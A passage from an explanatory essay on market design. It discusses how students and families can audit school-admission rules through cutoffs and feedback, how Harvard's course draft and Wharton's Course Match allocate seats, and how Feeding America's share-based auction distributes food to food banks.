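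When students choose in a fixed order, the auditor needs to check only the first student whose school differs between the announced outcome and the challenger. In the first example, the office announced c for Alice, b for Bob and a for Carol, and the challenger gives c to Alice, a to Bob and b to Carol. Alice has the same school in both, so the auditor checks Bob. He prefers a to b, so the announced outcome is wrong. The auditor doesn't need the rest of Bob's ranking or any of Carol's.

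Deferred acceptance violates Arrow's condition. In the example with scores, it gives Alice a and Bob b if Carol lists c first, but it gives Alice b and Bob a if Carol lists a first and c second. Carol gets c either way, so she is indifferent between the two outcomes, and Alice's and Bob's rankings are the same in both cases. The choice between the outcomes therefore depends on how Carol ranks school a, which she doesn't get in either outcome.

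### What one participant can detect

Möller asks what a participant can detect without sharing information with others. In the main model, everyone can see all the scores and the whole assignment, and only the rankings are private. A deviation from the announced rule is safe if, for each participant, what they see is consistent with the rule under some rankings the others might have submitted. A rule is transparent if it has no safe deviations.

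This definition adapts Akbarpour and Li's definition of a credible auction. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) explains that they call an auction credible if the seller has no safe deviation that increases revenue. In the second-price auction above, charging 90 is such a deviation. Möller makes no assumption about motives, since an admissions office may deviate by mistake.

A rule is a safe deviation from deferred acceptance exactly when it never causes justified envy or wastes seats. Anyone with justified envy can see it, because they know their own ranking and can look up who has the seat and with what score. Conversely, if an outcome has neither problem, each participant can imagine that all the others listed their assigned schools first. Deferred acceptance would then have rejected the participant from every school they like better, because each is full of students with higher scores,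 and assigned them the same school they got. An office that announces deferred acceptance therefore commits itself to avoiding justified envy, even if it secretly uses another rule.

The office can keep this commitment and still harm students. When Alice got b and Bob got a, nobody had justified envy, but both could have had their first choice. Deferred acceptance would produce this outcome if schools made the offers. In 1995 the programme that matches new doctors with US hospitals faced claims that it had broken its promise to use a rule that doctors couldn't manipulate. Roth and Peranson later verified this.

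Top trading cycles offers less protection. If only Alice and Bob take part, with the same rankings and scores at a and b as before, this rule should also give both their first choice. The office can again give each the other's favourite, since each will suppose that the other wanted it. Under top trading cycles, however, this outcome breaks the office's promise of efficiency.

Möller proves that a strategy-proof rule that is either efficient or free of justified envy and waste is transparent only if people pick one after another. If the rule is efficient, each person's choice may determine who picks next. Everyone can then work out the order from the published assignment and check their own turn. Grigoryan and Möller find that some of these rules are still hard to audit, because in their model people see only their own assignments.

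If the office can guarantee that the rule it really uses is strategy-proof, any deviation from deferred acceptance is detectable, because no other strategy-proof rule always avoids justified envy and waste. Top trading cycles can still have undetectable deviations under the same guarantee. The guarantee is hard to prove because strategy-proofness depends on the results students would have got from lists they never submitted.

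### Cutoffs as proof

A city can make checking much easier by publishing each school's cutoff, the lowest score among the students it admitted. Under deferred acceptance, each student should have a place at the highest-ranked school on their list whose cutoff they meet. If the cutoffs in the example are 70 at a, 70 at b and 90 at c, Alice meets the cutoff at her favourite, a, so she should have a place there. Each student can check this by comparing their score with the cutoff at each school they prefer to their own. If all students pass this test, nobody has justified envy. The check uses only rankings and scores, not utilities.

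Cutoffs can look correct even if the office didn't run deferred acceptance. If it gives b to Alice and a to Bob, the cutoffs become 90 at all three schools. Alice misses the cutoff at a by 20 points and meets the one at b, so her place looks right, as do Bob's and Carol's. These cutoffs and the lower ones from deferred acceptance both fill every seat, and showing that the lower ones would also have worked requires everyone's lists.

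Hakimov and Raghavan separate two problems in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*. Students can't tell whether the admissions office calculated their places correctly (verifiability) or whether it used the promised procedure at all (transparency). Public cutoffs solve the verifiability problem, as do procedures in which students name one school at a time and learn from the responses. Using both solves the transparency problem.

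For example, suppose that Alice applies to a, Bob to b and Carol to c, and that the office publishes the current cutoffs after every round. To move Alice to b, the office must first reject her from a and publish a cutoff there above her score. It can't pretend that b or c has no applicants, because Bob or Carol would notice. Alice then sees that all three schools have an applicant although she has no place. That would require a fourth student, and she knows there are only three.

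Hakimov and Raghavan also ran a laboratory experiment to test whether people can use this kind of feedback. As Hakimov describes it, participants took part in several versions of deferred acceptance, and the experiment measured how well they could verify their own places. The results strongly supported both solutions. The versions gave participants different information but used the same rule, so a city could make deferred acceptance easier to check without changing how it assigns places. However, running it in rounds would require families to respond several times, which may be hard in a large city.

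Reserved seats make it harder to check an admission against published cutoffs. Suppose a school's cutoff is 80 for open seats and 65 for seats reserved for a disadvantaged group. An eligible student who scores 85 qualifies for both types, so the cutoffs alone don't show which one the student should have received. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions*, by Hu and Zhang, requires that students be able to confirm both their school and their type of seat from their own score and the cutoffs. Among strategy-proof rules that never give students a place they find unacceptable, essentially only deferred acceptance meets this requirement, and only with one of two ways of filling seats. Hu and Zhang recommend the one that gives eligible students a reserved seat only if they can't get an open one. Under that rule, an eligible student admitted with 85 must have an open seat, and one admitted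 with 70 must have a reserved seat.

Cutoffs would have revealed little of what happened in Chicago. If a school with 30 places quietly gives five to friends of the principal, it admits only 25 students through the lottery. The cutoff becomes stricter, but every family that checks its result against it still finds the result correct. To detect the problem, families would also need to know how many places each school had and how many it filled through the lottery. Selective elementary schools had only one failed admission that year, and the Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General suggests this may be because the city watched them more closely.

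### Checking a token market

In Hylland and Zeckhauser's token market, prices could serve the same purpose as cutoffs. In their example with three people, the person who gets b for certain can check from the prices that one token buys no better lottery. The organiser still has to publish only one number per school, but the participant must compare lotteries, and the check is only as reliable as the utilities they reported.

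Participants also can't tell from the prices whether the market cleared. An organiser could set prices too high and keep some places back. To rule this out, outsiders would need to see every participant's chances and add them up for each school. To check that each lottery was the best affordable one, they would also need everyone's reported utilities, perhaps without names. Reported utilities reveal more about families than rankings do.

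Checking the prices against complete records is easy, even though finding them may be very hard. A computer goes through the participants one by one, finds the best lottery each can afford and compares the total demand with the number of places. If the organiser could compute the prices only approximately, some participants will find a slightly better lottery that they could have afforded. They can't distinguish rounding from favouritism unless they know how large an error the organiser allows.

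The organiser must also prove that the final draw was fair. A student who had a 70% chance of a place and didn't get it can't tell bad luck from cheating. Lotteries that break ties between students with equal priority raise the same problem, and a public draw addresses both.

Grigoryan and Möller apply their index to school places, housing, auctions, majority voting and affirmative action, but not to token markets. There is therefore no index value for a token market to compare with the Boston mechanism's 2 and deferred acceptance's N.

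## Course seats and food banks: systems that ask for numbers

A token market with equal budgets works well only if people can say how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Some business schools and Feeding America, the largest hunger-relief network in the United States, have tried asking for this information on a large scale. The schools have students put numbers on courses, and Feeding America has food banks bid for truckloads of food.

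### Harvard's draft

*The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) describes a draft that Harvard Business School had used since the mid-1990s to give about 900 second-year students ten courses each. Each student submits only a ranked list of courses. A computer then picks for them, one course per round, in a random order that reverses after each round.

Students can gain by misreporting, as under the picking order ABBA. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each take two of four courses, and every course has two seats. Alice ranks them a, b, c, d, Bob b, a, c, d, and Carol a, c, d, b. If all three report honestly, Alice and Carol take both seats in a in the first round, and Bob ends up with b and c. If Bob instead lists a first, he gets a and then b, unless he picks last in the first round, in which case he gets b and c as before. The lie gives him a two in three chance of his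 two favourites and never leaves him worse off, whatever his utilities are. Alice and Carol are worse off, because each now has a one in three chance of missing a.

Researchers usually see only the lists that students submit, which may be strategic. At Harvard they also had a survey from May 2005, in which about half the class named their five favourite courses. Budish and Cantillon compared it with the lists used to allocate seats, which students submitted in July after a trial run had shown them which courses would fill up. Between May and July, demand fell significantly for 26 of the 47 courses that had spare seats in the trial run and rose significantly for none of them. Among the 12 courses that were at least twice oversubscribed, demand rose significantly for seven and fell significantly for none. When students were again asked for their true preferences the following January, their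 answers differed from the May survey for only 16% of courses, compared with 49% for the July lists. This is evidence against the possibility that students had simply changed their minds by July, although the January survey had only 163 respondents and so was less able to detect changes.

Budish and Cantillon then simulated what would have happened if students had been honest, and what would have happened under random serial dictatorship, with all ten picks in a single turn. The final figures come from Budish and Cantillon (2011), in *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"*:

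| | Average rank of the ten courses (best possible: 5.5) | Students who get their favourite | Students who get their ten favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with honest lists | 7.66 | 82.2% | 1.5% |
| Draft with the lists students submitted | 7.99 | 63.3% | 2.2% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 8.74 | 49.0% | 29.7% |

Students' strategic lists did real damage, but random serial dictatorship, which is strategy-proof, would have done more. It lets a lucky student take a tenth choice before an unlucky one gets a first choice, which helps the lucky student a little and may hurt the other a lot. Budish and Cantillon call this callousness. In a model with many students who each take ten courses and have unrelated tastes, 95% of students who report honestly would get their favourite course in the draft, compared with 50% under random serial dictatorship.

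These comparisons depend on what we assume about utilities. In the 2010 version of the paper, no student's ranking alone showed which of the two rules that student would prefer. If the steps between ranks are equal and students don't mind risk, 81% prefer the draft. If preferences are lexicographic, 75% do. It is reassuring that most students prefer the draft under two such different assumptions, though neither allows for courses that are worth more or less together than separately.

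Budish and Cantillon also designed a draft that still uses only rankings but has a computer choose the order of each student's picks. The computer works out when each course will run out and gets each student's favourite with the latest pick that still secures it, which frees earlier picks for other courses. It then does the same for the second favourite, and so on. In a large class, students then do best by ranking courses honestly. On the Harvard data, assuming equal steps in value between ranks and no aversion to risk, 60% of students preferred this version and 39% preferred the actual draft.

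### Market prices for whole schedules

A ranked list of courses can't show that two of them cover much the same ground. The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania therefore asks students for numbers in Course Match, a system that Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe. Students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can adjust the combined value of any pair up or down. Suppose a student values course a at 90, b at 80 and c at 60, and subtracts 40 for taking a and b together. Then a and b together are worth 130, while a and c are worth 150, even though b ranks above c. Students couldn't rank every schedule instead, because there are about 43 billion ways to choose five courses from 350.

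In Course Match, as in Hylland and Zeckhauser's token market, a computer spends each student's budget on the best schedule they can afford. But students buy whole seats instead of chances at seats, so equal budgets can cause a problem. Suppose two students have 100 tokens each and both want the last seat in a course above everything else. At any price up to 100, both try to buy it, and at any higher price neither can. If one of them has 101 tokens, a price of 100.5 lets only that student buy the seat. Course Match therefore gives students slightly different budgets.

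Budish proved in 2011 that with nearly equal budgets there are always prices at which demand almost matches the number of seats. The square root of the sum of the squared excesses and shortfalls across courses is at most √(2kM)/2 for M courses and k courses per student. For 350 courses and five per student this is about 30, however many students there are. Nearly equal budgets also limit envy. If Alice prefers Bob's schedule to her own, it must cost slightly more than her budget. Without one of his more expensive courses she could have bought it, so she would not envy what is left.

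Students have little reason to lie in such a market. In the draft, Bob gained by asking early for a popular course. In the market, a student who overstates the value of a popular course only makes the computer spend tokens that would have bought something better. As in Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, the remaining gain from influencing prices is tiny when many people take part. Budish and Cantillon report that Budish's market did better than both the draft and random serial dictatorship on the Harvard data.

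Finding the prices takes a lot of computing. For each trial list of prices, the computer must find every student's best affordable schedule, so a million trial lists for Wharton's 1,700 students would mean solving 1.7 billion problems. Budish and colleagues studied two semesters of full use, with up to 350 courses in each, and found the results fair and efficient. Surveys showed large gains in students' satisfaction and in how fair they thought the system was. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) presents a newer, much faster algorithm that leaves no excess demand on real course data and gives students less to gain from lying. A variant of it is in use. According to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024), several business schools have replaced course bidding with this kind of market.

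### Whether students can report the numbers

Using reported values efficiently doesn't help if the values are wrong. Before Wharton adopted the system, Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested for this problem in an experiment with 132 of its MBA students. In small groups, the students reported values and adjustments for 25 courses and also took part in a version of Wharton's existing auction, in which students bid tokens for individual courses. The researchers worked out the schedules each system would produce, then showed students pairs of complete schedules and asked which they preferred. Some pairs compared a student's own schedules from the two systems. Others included schedules that fellow participants had received, to measure envy.

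About one comparison in six contradicted the numbers the same student had reported, and students made little use of the adjustments for pairs. These mistakes reduced the benefits of the new system. Even so, more students preferred their schedule from the new system than the one from the auction, and fewer envied another student's schedule. These results helped persuade Wharton to switch.

When a student's choice between two schedules contradicts the numbers they reported, either could be wrong. The choices were also hypothetical, and valuing 25 courses is easier than valuing 350. Still, the experiment shows that inaccurate numbers can be useful. The auction was difficult for students in its own way, because they had to decide how much a course was worth and guess how much others would bid.

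More recently, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, try to correct the mistakes by using a machine-learning model to choose further questions for each student, each a choice between two schedules. Suppose the student in the example above forgot to enter the adjustment of −40. The numbers then put a and b at 170 and a and c at 150. If the student nevertheless chooses a and c, the report must be off by at least 20. The error could be that b is worth less than 80, that c is worth more than 60, or that a and b overlap, so later questions are needed to tell these explanations apart.

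In simulations based on real data, asking students ten questions about which of two schedules they preferred raised their average utility by 7% to 11% and that of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%. The simulated students made mistakes of the kind found at Wharton, so the gains for real students could be different. This repair relies on comparisons, which people seem to find easier than scores. The comparisons also rank whole schedules, which a ranked list of courses can't do.

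### Food banks that bid

Feeding America supplies more than 200 food banks, which pass food on to local charities. It used to allot each food bank pounds of food in proportion to a measure of need based on poverty and population. When a load came in, staff called the food bank at the top of a list. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) points out that this food bank might not need or want the load. Feeding America had no good way to know, because on average it supplied only 10% of the food a food bank distributed and knew little about the rest, according to an account on Market Design, the economist Alvin Roth's blog. Loads also travelled long distances, and the system was so slow that it discouraged some donors.

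In 2005 Feeding America replaced the list with an online auction. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016), by Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the auction, describes the system. Food banks bid in "shares", a currency that buys nothing else, and receive the same number of shares per client. Twice a day they bid for loads in sealed first-price auctions. Each night the system redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks by a formula based on need. A food bank that has saved more than a set number of shares gets no more, because one that rarely bids probably has enough food (Conversable Economist, *How Food Banks Use Markets*, 2017).

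The prices revealed how much more food banks valued some foods than others, which the old system had ignored. The American Economic Association reports that food banks could get seven pounds of cheaper food, such as snacks or processed vegetables, for the price of one pound of more expensive food, such as cereal or meat. A rule that gives out equal pounds treats a pound of each as equivalent. Under the new system, some food banks chose quantity and others chose quality, and Prendergast attributes much of the gain to this sorting.

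Donations rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time Feeding America switched to an auction. The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* reports that within half a year, 97% of food banks had won at least one load and the amount Feeding America allocated had risen by more than 35%. A faster system may well attract donors, but the timing alone doesn't prove the auction caused the whole increase in donations.

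The economist Samuel Altmann used the bids to estimate the value of choice. In his model, replacing the old system with the auction raised welfare as much as a 32.7% increase in food would have. Most of the gain arises because the auction offers many loads at once, so food banks can compare them, while the old system offered loads one after another. In an earlier draft, Altmann estimated the gain at 17.1%. Both estimates are large, but their size depends heavily on the model, which has to infer how much food each food bank had in stock.

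### Why a bid says more than a score

If food banks only had to say how urgently they needed each load, they could call every load urgent, just as voters can exaggerate under range voting. Bidding with shares discourages this because shares spent on one load can't be spent on another. Suppose a food bank values a load of vegetables at 10 and can usually get one for 1,000 shares, so 100 shares are worth 1 to it. It should then bid up to 3,000 shares for a load of cereal that it values at 30, and up to 500 for a load of snacks that it values at 5. If it spends 3,000 on the snacks, it gives up three loads of vegetables, worth 30 in total, for something worth 5.

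A food bank may bid less than an item is worth to it, because the winner pays its own bid. If it expects weak competition for the cereal, it will offer less than 3,000. But if it bids 2,000, it must value the cereal at 20 or more, unless it has made a mistake.

This argument works because there is always another auction. In a course-bidding system like the one described in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025), students divide a fixed number of points among the courses they want, and leftover points are useless after the last course is allocated. A student with 100 points left who wants only one more course will therefore bid all 100, however much they want it. Course Match avoids this problem without repeated auctions because one budget covers a whole schedule and the computer does the bidding. Doubling all of a student's values has no effect, and overstating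 one of them distorts that student's own schedule.

The budgets also take the place of a common scale for utility. A food bank that serves twice as many clients gets twice as many shares, so its bids can count for twice as much. Feeding America makes this judgment about need in advance, and the bids can't show whether it is right.

### What the numbers cost

Bidding is hardest for small food banks. According to The Week, they bid less often on some kinds of load and so have less practice at judging what to offer. Feeding America gave everyone access to past prices and let food banks ask its staff to bid for them, although none had asked when The Week reported on the system. Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor* lists other help, including interest-free credit in shares, joint bids for a truckload too big for one food bank, and a committee that hears requests for extra shares.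 It also says that directors' enthusiasm, once they understood the system, was crucial to its acceptance. Food banks can also make negative bids, receiving shares for taking food that nobody wants but a donor insists on giving.

Students at Wharton use their system only once a semester and don't have to guess what others will do, but they have to assign numbers to many courses, including some they know little about. Harvard's form was easier to fill in, but deciding what to put on it was harder. Most students there seem to have coped, since 82% of those in the 2010 version of Budish and Cantillon's study submitted lists consistent with a best response to everyone else's.

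The auction needs almost no computing and, like other first-price auctions, is easy to check. The draft is a little harder to check but simple to explain. Course Match requires the most trust, because students can check their own schedules against the prices but can't rerun the search that produced the prices.

### What the organisers cannot check

Harvard could tell that many lists were strategic only because it had also run a survey in which students lost nothing by being honest. The submitted lists alone don't show this, since a student who puts a popular course first may really like it best.

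Follow-up questions can show when a Wharton student's reported values don't match their choices, and the student can then correct one or the other. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a student who misjudges a course before taking it will report the wrong value and make the same error in every comparison. Measures of fairness and efficiency based on the reported values include these errors, so the students' choices between schedules are better evidence that Course Match works.

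Feeding America's bids are firmer evidence, because a winning bid uses up shares that could have bought other food. But a bid shows only what a food bank's managers were willing to give up, and they may misjudge what their clients need. Two food banks may bid the same for a load of cereal even though one has empty shelves and the other wants more variety. The bidding data don't include food banks' stocks, so Altmann had to estimate them from what the food banks had won earlier.
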